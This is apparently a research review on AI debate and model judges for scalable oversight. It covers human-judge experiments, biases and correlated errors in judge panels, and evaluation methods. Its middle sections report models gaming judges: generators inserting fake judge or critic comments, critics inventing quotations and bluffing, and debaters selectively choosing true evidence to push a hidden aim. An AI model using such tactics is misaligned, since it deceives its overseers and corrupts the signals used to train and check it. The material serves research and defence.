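One pair of specific statements concerned American policy in the 1970s: the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and gave up because they weren't viable. The debater with the true statement cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants were told not to look anything up, and there was no source text to check quotations against.

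In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which defended one of the two statements.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
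| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant. Consultants changed more minds than debaters did, but about as often for the worse as for the better. They also raised people's confidence more than debaters did, without making their judgments much more accurate.

Still, 57.6% is low for a choice between two answers. Random guessing would average 50%, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well as these judges about 9% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate improved people's answers than that it made them reliable. Much of the improvement came from people who started with the wrong general belief. They were right 20.0% of the time before the debate and 44.4% afterwards, which is still worse than guessing. Those who started with the right belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%.

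The final scores for debate and consultancy were 57.6% and 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve. Debate's advantage is clearer in the direction in which people changed their minds.

A likely reason for the low scores is that people who can't check a claim have trouble telling whether it is true or invented. Khan and colleagues' judges, by contrast, had verified quotations.

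Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the main group, but the result was not significantly better than chance. The researchers wrote all the questions, which were short and factual, and no outside experts verified the statements. The lawyer's question about clause 14 takes more interpretation, and she can check the contract.

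### Voting, discussion and confidence

After the experiment, the researchers formed 72 groups of three people who had judged the same debate and worked out how each group would have voted. A simple majority would have been right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and in 62.5% afterwards.

Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence did slightly better. If two judges choose the first statement with confidence 30 and 40, and a third judge chooses the second statement with confidence 90, the second statement wins by 90 to 70. The weighted vote's score rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them, the highest of any procedure for human judges.

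The weighted vote was right in 47 of 72 groups (65.3%), only two more than the simple majority (62.5%). Voting may not have added much either, since individual judges in the debate and discussion conditions were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. A vote corrects mistakes that judges make separately, but all three members of a group had read the same misleading argument. In groups where most members started with the wrong general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time.

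Discussing the debate afterwards did not make people more accurate. In one condition of Carro and colleagues' study, 127 people discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes. The number with the right answer went from 80 to 79, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The participants had all read the same transcript, so they had little to tell one another. The hiring groups that Córdova and colleagues studied did benefit from a well-run discussion, but their members held different facts. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

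Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to keep. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Dropping verdicts reduces coverage, the share of cases that still get a verdict. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 27.6% of the verdicts and improved accuracy by one more point, to 75.0%.

So one in four of the most confident verdicts was wrong. Khan and colleagues got much better results with the same method. Their judges were 94% accurate on the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% sure. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 88% of the time when they claimed to be at least 95% sure. A judge's confidence helps to rank verdicts by reliability, but it shouldn't be read as the chance of being right.

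### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues also had models judge the debates. This table shows the percentage of correct answers from judges who received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
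| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline falls just short of significance, but the model did significantly worse with consultancy, dropping from 84.4% to 76.6%.

People improved more than most of the models did, but almost every model still gave more right answers than people at the end, so the paper's title can give the wrong impression. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could do little for them except introduce doubt. The experiment is therefore a poor imitation of the case that oversight is meant for, where the judge doesn't know the answer. All of these judges are also well behind the strongest models now available.

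The researchers instructed model judges to hold either a true or a false general belief, so that some would start out wrong. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 follow its assigned belief more closely. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro departed from its assigned belief more readily, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges had to answer from the assigned point of view but also revise it if given strong enough reasons. The differences between the models may therefore reflect how each handled these conflicting instructions rather than how well it weighed the arguments.

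The small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second.

Panels of models did best when their members differed. The judges in these tests again had assigned beliefs. Seven judges drawn from five models improved their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the debate, while seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Forcing three copies to agree clearly lowered accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

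The reason seems to be conformity. The table shows what share of outvoted judges in the seven-member panels changed their answer during the discussion.

| Outvoted judge's assigned belief | Seven copies of one model | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| True (gave up the right answer) | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| False (adopted the right answer) | 8.6% | 27.8% |

In panels made up of copies of one model, outvoted judges who were right gave in more readily than those who were wrong, while in mixed panels those who were wrong gave in more readily. Members of the mixed panels also had different invented personas, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven didn't significantly improve its final accuracy. This is consistent with models often making the same mistakes, which *SLMJury* (2026) also found among the best small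 judge models.

### Right verdict, wrong impression

All these experiments score the verdict and nothing else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that this misses something. There are usually many honest ways to win a debate, and a debater can choose among them for reasons of its own. They write a debater's total reward as

U = Φ + λΨ

where Φ measures success at the official task, such as winning, Ψ measures some hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives to that aim. If several arguments all win, Φ is the same for each of them, and the debater is free to pick the one with the highest Ψ.

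Their example is a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame, even though the debate isn't about who or what was at fault.

Suppose the bridge has eight serious defects, any one of which makes it unsafe. Some are rusted joints, which suggest neglect, and the others are cracked welds, which suggest bad design. The judge knows that there are six of one kind and two of the other, and thinks either kind is equally likely to be the more common one. There are actually two rusted joints and six cracked welds, but the debater presents only the rusted joints.

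If the judge assumes that the debater picked its two examples at random, the chance of getting two rusted joints is

6/8 × 5/7 = 30/56 if rust is the common defect

2/8 × 1/7 = 2/56 if cracked welds are

The judge's belief that rust is the common defect should then rise from 50% to 30/32, or about 94%. Every statement in the debate was true, and the judge correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe. But the judge is left almost certain that neglect was to blame, when most of the evidence points to the design.

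A judge who knew that the debater wanted to blame neglect would still put the probability that neglect was the cause at 50% after seeing two rusted joints, because the debater could have found two either way.

The opponent doesn't help in this example, because its job is to argue that the bridge is safe, and mentioning the six cracked welds would weaken its case. An opponent protects the judge on the question in dispute, but on other questions only if it happens to gain by speaking up.

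Holland and colleagues prove a more abstract version. In the debate they study, one side reports a probability at each step of a long calculation, and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. The first side can nudge every report slightly in one direction, according to some hidden fact. If the nudges are small enough, its chance of winning hardly changes. The information that the transcript gives away nevertheless grows at least in proportion to

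(size of the nudge)² × number of steps

until the hidden fact is fully revealed. A nudge ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many steps to reveal as much.

Their partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over a run of recent steps as well as each single error. Checking the average over 100 steps exposes nudges about ten times smaller than checking a single step does, but it gives the judge more to verify. The proof measures how much a transcript reveals, not how far it misleads someone, and Holland and colleagues didn't test human judges. The remedy also needs numerical reports, so it wouldn't catch the choice of rusted joints.

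The lawyer could have the same problem. The debater arguing for termination might win fairly on clause 14 while quoting only the supplier's most embarrassing service reports. The lawyer would judge the clause correctly, but might then negotiate with the supplier as if it had acted in bad faith, which neither debater had argued.

### Instructions for human judges

1. Before you read the debate, write down your answer and your confidence from 0 to 100. If you later change your mind, find the passage that changed it and check that passage first.
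2. Read the debate alone, and read more than one round. In a quarter of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined after debates, the judge had stopped after the first round. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after changing sides. If the last round changes your mind, ask for one more so that the other side can reply.
3. Check the decisive quotations in the source, along with the sentences around them. If there is no source to check, treat your verdict as weak, however sure you feel.
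4. Decide only the question that the debaters argued. If you come away with a firm opinion about something else, have someone look into it separately.
5. Write down your verdict and your confidence before you hear what any other judge thinks.
6. Vote, and count each vote by its confidence. Discuss the case only if the judges have read different material, and keep the original votes.
7. If the decision can wait, act only on verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, and mark the rest unresolved.

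The evidence for these steps is uneven. Carro and colleagues asked every participant for a first opinion, so we can't tell from their experiment whether writing it down makes a judge more accurate. Writing it down does let the judge see what the debate changed. The threshold of 75 comes from short factual questions, so a legal department should adjust it once it has its own results.

Suppose three lawyers judge the clause 14 debate in this way.

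| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer | Yes, 60 | No, 80 |
| Second lawyer | Yes, 55 | Yes, 50 |
| Third lawyer | No, 40 | No, 65 |

The weighted vote is 145 to 50 against termination. The first lawyer changed sides because of clause 3, so she reads the whole clause, including the part that neither debater quoted. Only her verdict reaches 75. If the company has until March to decide, it should treat the question as unresolved and get another opinion before it gives up on ending the contract.

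## Using models as judges

Three lawyers can judge one debate about clause 14, but if their company ran the same debate on all 1,000 of its supplier contracts, a model would have to judge most of them. Developers have this problem on a larger scale, because training can require a verdict on every answer the model produces. Model judges are cheap and fast, but they make systematic errors, and a model trained to win a judge's approval can learn to exploit those errors.

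### Setting up a model judge

A model judge is an ordinary language model prompted to give a verdict. For a single rating, it reads one answer and marks it right or wrong, or scores it from 1 to 5. For a pairwise comparison, it reads two answers, or both sides of a debate, and picks one. A rubric splits the verdict into criteria, such as whether an answer quotes the clause it relies on and whether it addresses the January renewal.

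The judge can receive the whole rubric at once or each criterion in a separate request. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tried both on material that included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. They prefer separate requests because a good impression on one criterion can raise the ratings on the others, but their main conclusions were the same either way. They also shuffled the order of the permitted ratings so that a judge that tends to pick the first option wouldn't always favour the same rating.

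For pairwise comparisons, the usual precaution is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times, and otherwise record a tie. Another precaution is repeated sampling, asking the same judge several times and averaging its verdicts. This reduces chance variation, but a judge that misunderstands clause 3 will probably misunderstand it every time.

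Reasoning before giving a verdict makes judges more accurate on some tasks but not others. *SLMJury* tested 13 small models as judges, comparing verdicts of at most ten tokens with verdicts given after long reasoning. Quick verdicts were more accurate for eight of the 13 models on mathematics, while reasoning was better for eight on general questions. On one test of common sense, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. But these judges had the correct answer in their prompts, so in mathematics they often only had to compare two numbers. A ten-token verdict is riskier in a live debate, where the judge has no answer key.

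Weaker judges are also sensitive to the tone of their instructions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when it was prompted to be lenient, while Qwen3-14B's barely changed.

### Position, length and family

A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped the order of the two answers in 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0% of its verdicts, while releases of the much stronger MiniMax M2 changed 11.7% to 14.7%. Newer models still have this bias; in Han and Kim's test, Claude Opus 5.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on about one comparison in ten and GPT-6 Luna on about one in five.

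Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. Yang and colleagues measured it by adding harmless padding to answers. As with position bias, their measure fell, from 0.547 for the smallest judge to roughly 0.13 for MiniMax. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that verbosity bias differs between model families. A correction that works for one company's judge may therefore fail, or overcorrect, with another's.

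Family preference is harder to measure, because a judge from a strong family may prefer that family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses several ways to separate bias from answer quality, such as comparing how different judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with medical answers and found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

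Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the judges' bias toward related models, so the judges were mostly responding to something in the answers themselves. Labelling two debaters A and B therefore does little to stop a judge from favouring a related model.

The preference isn't universal. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found it in five of six judges, with Claude Haiku 4.5 close to zero. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three families and found no significant preference after removing differences in difficulty and quality. Han and Kim compared judges with human voters and found that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own developers' systems more than the voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured its developer's less. GPT-6 Luna had no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's. A judge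 from a third company is a sensible choice for a debate between models from two others, but it may still favour one side.

### Rankings that change with the judge

These biases would matter less if they cancelled out over many comparisons. Han and Kim tested this on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people read two anonymous replies to their own request and vote for one. Five judge models from three companies compared the same replies, and the researchers used each judge's verdicts to rank nine AI systems.

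Nine systems form 36 pairs. The second column of the table counts the pairs that the judge's and voters' rankings put in opposite order. The voters had a clear preference on 23 pairs, and the last column counts how many times the judge's result on those pairs was also clear and matched theirs.

| Judge | Pairs in the opposite order | Clear conclusions that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
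| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 of 36 | 7 of 14 |

Two cheap models agreed with the voters more than Claude Opus 5.5 did. They are therefore better at predicting what visitors to the site like, but not necessarily right more often, because people can vote for a pleasant reply that contains a mistake.

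Collecting more verdicts doesn't fix a ranking if the judge tends to favor the wrong option. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna's results still didn't settle on the voters' preference for 16 of the 23 pairs.

People who have no human votes often check a judge's conclusion by asking a second judge. When Haiku and Flash-Lite checked each other, they agreed on all 23 pairs, including one they both got wrong, so the check added nothing. When either of them checked Luna, seven of the eight shared conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Someone who sees only that two judges agree can't tell which case they are in.

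Judges' rankings also change with the task. No judge that Yang and colleagues tested was best on all four of their datasets. In *SLMJury*, Phi-4 ranked first of 16 models at marking answers right or wrong but ninth at scoring conversations. The legal department should therefore choose its judge by testing candidates on contract questions, since a general leaderboard may rank them differently.

### Why more judges help less than expected

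If one judge is unreliable, a panel seems like the obvious remedy. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time, and who err independently, produce a correct majority with probability

3 × 0.7² − 2 × 0.7³ = 78.4%

Models seldom err independently. **Error correlation**, written ρ, measures how far their mistakes coincide. At ρ = 0, learning that one judge is wrong tells you nothing about the others. At ρ = 1, all of them are wrong on exactly the same cases. For judges with 70% accuracy and ρ = 0.7, if one is wrong on a case, another is wrong on it with probability

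0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%

Yang and colleagues predict a panel's accuracy with the beta-binomial model. Each case has its own value q, the chance that any one judge gets it right, and the judges then vote independently with that chance. Across cases, q averages to the judges' accuracy p and follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters

α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

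A high correlation pushes q towards 0 or 1, so nearly every judge gets the easy cases right and the hard ones wrong. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, s is 0.429, α is 0.3 and β is 0.129. The majority's accuracy is the average of 3q² − 2q³ over all cases.

- average of q² = 0.7 × (0.3 + 1) / (0.429 + 1) = 0.6370
- average of q³ = 0.6370 × (0.3 + 2) / (0.429 + 2) = 0.6033
- accuracy of the majority = 3 × 0.6370 − 2 × 0.6033 = 70.4%

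Adding two judges to the first raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A panel of five would reach 70.6%, compared with 83.7% if the judges erred independently. The next table shows where the benefit is lost.

| Judges who are right | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 34.3% | 60.3% |
| Two | 44.1% | 10.1% |
| One | 18.9% | 8.8% |
| None | 2.7% | 20.8% |

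A majority vote helps when it outvotes a single mistaken judge. This happens in 44.1% of cases when the judges' errors are independent, but in only 10.1% when they are correlated. A unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time with independent errors and 74% with correlated ones.

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for repeated samples from one model. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges and 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges on the tricky comparisons. Increasing the number of votes from one to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Typically, the beta-binomial prediction was within one percentage point of the panel's accuracy, and the prediction that assumed independent errors was off by eight or nine points.

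Mixing models from different companies lowers the correlation but doesn't remove it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

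9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more such judges could never raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered little of the loss, even when the method had access to the correct answers. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the number of effective votes was also about two when the judges picked the better of two chatbot answers.

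*SLMJury* also found little gain from combining small models as judges. The best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, while Phi-4 alone scored 89.55%. Letting the judges debate the verdict lowered accuracy in every configuration. Yang and colleagues saw large gains when a weak judge debated a strong one, but the gains may have come from the strong judge rather than the debate. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%.

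A judge with a very different design can still make the same mistakes as ordinary judges. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a model that writes no reasoning and only returns probabilities for the permitted ratings. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the ordinary judges' verdicts gave the same wrong rating. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about half that. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to another judge therefore saved money but gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

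A small panel still protects against choosing a bad judge when there are no cases with known outcomes to show which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the main test, so the panel did better than a judge picked at random. With a few hundred cases with known outcomes, it is usually cheaper to find the best judge and use that one alone.

### What happens when a model trains against a judge

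The judge errors discussed so far are accidental. When a model's reward depends on the judge's verdict, training selects for outputs that benefit from those errors. **Judge hacking** means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its systematic errors instead of by being right.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent can prevent this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts serve as the reward. The researchers trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics and used the correct answers only to measure the results. One round of training went as follows.

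1. The model acts as the generator. It reasons in private, then writes a solution.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the critic. It reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
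5. Training adjusts the model in both roles. The judge never changes.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a generator with the judge but no critic. At first it learned some mathematics, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It had begun to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

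With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer, and the generator's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Peak accuracy was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and rewarding correct answers directly.

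The gain of two percentage points is small and somewhat less certain than the statistics suggest, because they treat several attempts at one problem as independent. The steadiness matters more because developers can't see when accuracy peaks on a task without an answer key. If accuracy then declines, they will probably end up with a worse model than they could have had.

### The critic learns to hack too

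Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, stopped this, but they also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle fault properly.

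Even short critiques became less honest with training. The critic's usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did later. It pointed out steps that were missing, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and wrote in bold and capitals about catastrophic flaws. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution produced the same behaviour, so the reward had overridden the instruction to confirm correct solutions.

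Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. For that purpose, a critic may lie as long as the generator learns to write solutions that survive critique. The lawyer reads the critique itself, so a critic trained this way would be a poor choice for her exchange, however good the generator had become.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then made up quotations and claimed that the generator had misread problems, and the judge often accepted these claims. Allowing the generator a rebuttal undid much of the damage, but it did not help with the stronger judge.

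Two simpler remedies failed. Hacking emerged faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed one, because the judge favored solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring the generator to number its steps lowered peak accuracy and ended in worse hacking.

Another test suggests that the judge limits what debate can do. A critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict.

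### Why the experiments disagree

Debate has a mixed record in other recent experiments. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. In that study, the generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make spurious critiques and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer debates, some critics agreed with a solution and then argued against it in their last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

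In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did no training and used a critic that could agree or disagree with a solution. On programming problems and visual puzzles, its critiques improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the solution far less often once it had a critique to read. It summarised the critique when it should have verified it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference.

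In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with less compute by generating many solutions to each problem and selecting those the judge rated highest. Like training, this favors solutions the judge likes, but less strongly. On some programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's ratings but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic corrected this. Selecting the most damaging critiques as well brought no clear further gain.

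In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) left out the critic and varied the judge. Two very small models trained on school mathematics against judges that were at least as large, with one exception. During training, the share of one model's answers that a judge passed rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted mistakes looked ordinary. For example, one solution added up the 5, 8 and 28 pictures drawn by three children and got 31 instead of 41.

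| Experiment | Pressure on the solver | The critic | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Training | Rewarded for rejections, with a word limit | The judge stayed steady, though critics bluffed |
| Wells and colleagues | Training | Rewarded for rejections, with the last word | The judge rejected more correct solutions |
| Elasky and colleagues | None | Untrained and free to agree | Three of five judges improved |
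| Arcadia Alignment | Selection among samples | Fixed or selected | A fixed critic was enough |
| Wang | Training | None | Judges accepted more wrong answers |

The two training experiments conflict less than they seem to. In both, the generator became more accurate and the critic learned to bluff. The judges differed in how well they withstood the bluffing, probably because the critics had different numbers of real faults to find. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve nearly all of its problems before training. When almost every solution is right, a critic rewarded only for rejections has to invent faults. In the Google experiment, roughly a quarter of the solutions were still wrong at the peak, so an honest objection could often win.

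The judge and the word limit probably mattered too. Wells and colleagues' weaker judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a much older model than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kenton and colleagues saw similar bluffing succeed after they weakened their judge. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Google's main experiment. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so we can only guess at their relative importance.

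Elasky and colleagues saw little of this because their critic was untrained and hadn't had thousands of chances to learn that capital letters sway a judge. The critic was also free to agree with a solution, so it had no reason to attack one it thought was right.

Results conflict on whether the critic has to train alongside the generator. Arcadia Alignment's fixed critic did as well as a selected one, but in Google's preliminary runs, training against a fixed critic was no better than training with no critic. Selection can only pick from solutions the model would already write, whereas long training can teach the generator new ways to get past a fixed critic. This favours Google's result for heavy training, though both findings come from small or early tests.

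Wang's experiment addresses a different assumption, that hacking depends on how much stronger or weaker the judge is than the model being trained. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead reached the same level of hacking 3.5 times sooner, whereas the assumption predicts that a larger lead would slow hacking. The extent of hacking was more closely related to how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training. Twelve combinations of models are too few to rule out either explanation, and these judges answered yes or no without reasoning. Still, a judge can clearly be hacked even when it is stronger than the model it supervises.

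A judge's size is also a poor guide to how far it will shift towards accepting wrong answers. Wang measured this shift as a percentage of the distance between each judge's starting error rate and accepting every wrong answer. The shift was 37% for a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters, 67% for a Llama judge with 8 billion, and 85% for an OLMo judge with 7 billion.

### Checks before trusting a model judge

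1. **Test it on settled cases of the same kind.** The legal department could use 100 past contract disputes that its lawyers have already resolved, including wrong answers that sound convincing. If the judge gets 80 right, its true accuracy is probably between 71% and 87%, so small differences between candidates mean little.
2. **Count the two kinds of error separately.** A judge that accepts wrong answers causes different harm from one that rejects right answers, especially if its verdicts will train another model.
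3. **Swap the order.** Judge every pair both ways and report how many verdicts change.
4. **Pad an answer.** Add a few harmless sentences to the losing side. If it starts winning, cap the length of both sides or try another judge.
5. **Look for favourites.** Compare the judge's ratings of its own family's answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. Hiding the names isn't enough.
6. **Measure the correlation before paying for a panel.** Record which cases each judge gets wrong, then compare the panel with its best member on new cases.
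7. **Test the critic and the judge together.** Check that the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors. Then give the judge a false criticism of a correct answer, complete with an invented quotation, and see whether it looks at the source.
8. **Save every raw reply.** In Yang and colleagues' debates between judges, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened. Nobody can now tell how much of the apparent gain came from discussion.
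9. **Keep testing during training.** Have people or a program mark a fresh sample of answers at regular intervals. If the judge's approval rises and accuracy doesn't, stop and go back to an earlier version of the model.

The first eight checks test a judge under ordinary conditions, so passing them doesn't show that it would remain reliable during training. The results apply only to one version of one model with one prompt, and the department should repeat the checks if any of these changes. Swapping the order is worth keeping permanently, since it adds only one call per debate.

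## Measuring the quality of the outputs

Even if its judge passes all nine checks, the legal department still has to compare the system's memos with answers from outside the system. It needs that comparison to find out how many of the memos are right and whether the debates improve them more than a cheaper method would.

### An evaluation in six steps

1. Define an acceptable output before running anything. A memo might pass if it gives the right answer, quotes the clause that decides the question and mentions the strongest clause on the other side. Writing this down first rules out picking a standard afterwards that happens to suit the results. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, list 45 questions for people who evaluate with model judges, including what the criteria miss and whether the thing should be evaluated at all.
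2. Build a test set with known answers. The department could collect 200 settled contract questions, have two lawyers answer each one separately and ask a third to resolve disagreements. This rules out mistaking a persuasive memo for a correct one. Labels written by a model are weaker evidence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of 54 code-quality cases and a model labelled the rest, so agreement with those labels is mostly agreement with another model.
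3. Plant known errors. The department could take 80 sound memos and put one error in 40 of them, such as an invented quotation or a missing clause. If the critics catch 28 of the 40 and object to four of the untouched memos, they detect 70% of the errors and raise false alarms on 10% of the good work. This rules out the possibility that critics report few faults because they aren't looking. Even a perfect score has limits, since critics that miss 7% of such errors would still catch all 40 about one time in twenty.
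4. Choose baselines with the same budget. For answers, these are a single long answer and a vote. For oversight, they are consultancy and the lawyer's own reading in the same number of minutes. This rules out extra computation or extra time as the reason for a gain.
5. Run everything several times, which rules out a lucky run. Repeats can't replace questions, though. If five runs of the same question have a correlation of 0.8, then 1,000 results from 200 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 238 separate questions.
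6. Report the uncertainty, which rules out treating noise as progress. Suppose debate gets 120 of the 200 questions right and a vote gets 110. Debate alone is right on 22 questions and the vote alone on 12. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the five-point lead is weak evidence.

A judge model that gives consistent verdicts isn't necessarily right. Han and Kim had their judges make up to 500 comparisons three times each. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the same verdict all three times on every comparison, and GPT-6 Luna did so on 81%. Yet Flash-Lite's verdicts agreed only modestly with those of human voters.

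### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

Most of the basic measures come from one table of counts. Here the system has answered the 200 test questions, and a model judge has accepted or rejected each memo.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo is right | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Memo is wrong | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

- accuracy of the system = right memos / all memos = 120 / 200 = 60%
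- accuracy of the judge = correct verdicts / all verdicts = (114 + 56) / 200 = 85%
- false acceptance = wrong memos accepted / wrong memos = 24 / 80 = 30%
- false rejection = right memos rejected / right memos = 6 / 120 = 5%

The main result to report is the system's accuracy when debate is used to produce answers, and the judge's errors when it is used for oversight. The same formulas work for a human judge. A lawyer who reads only accepted memos should also know that 24 of the 138 accepted memos (17%) are wrong.

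A judge can have high accuracy just because nearly all the outputs are right. If 180 of 200 memos were right, a judge that accepted everything would score 90% without catching any of the 20 wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) helps detect this because it uses all four cells of the table (right and wrong outputs, accepted and rejected). It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

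MCC = (114 × 56 − 24 × 6) / √(138 × 62 × 120 × 80) = 0.69

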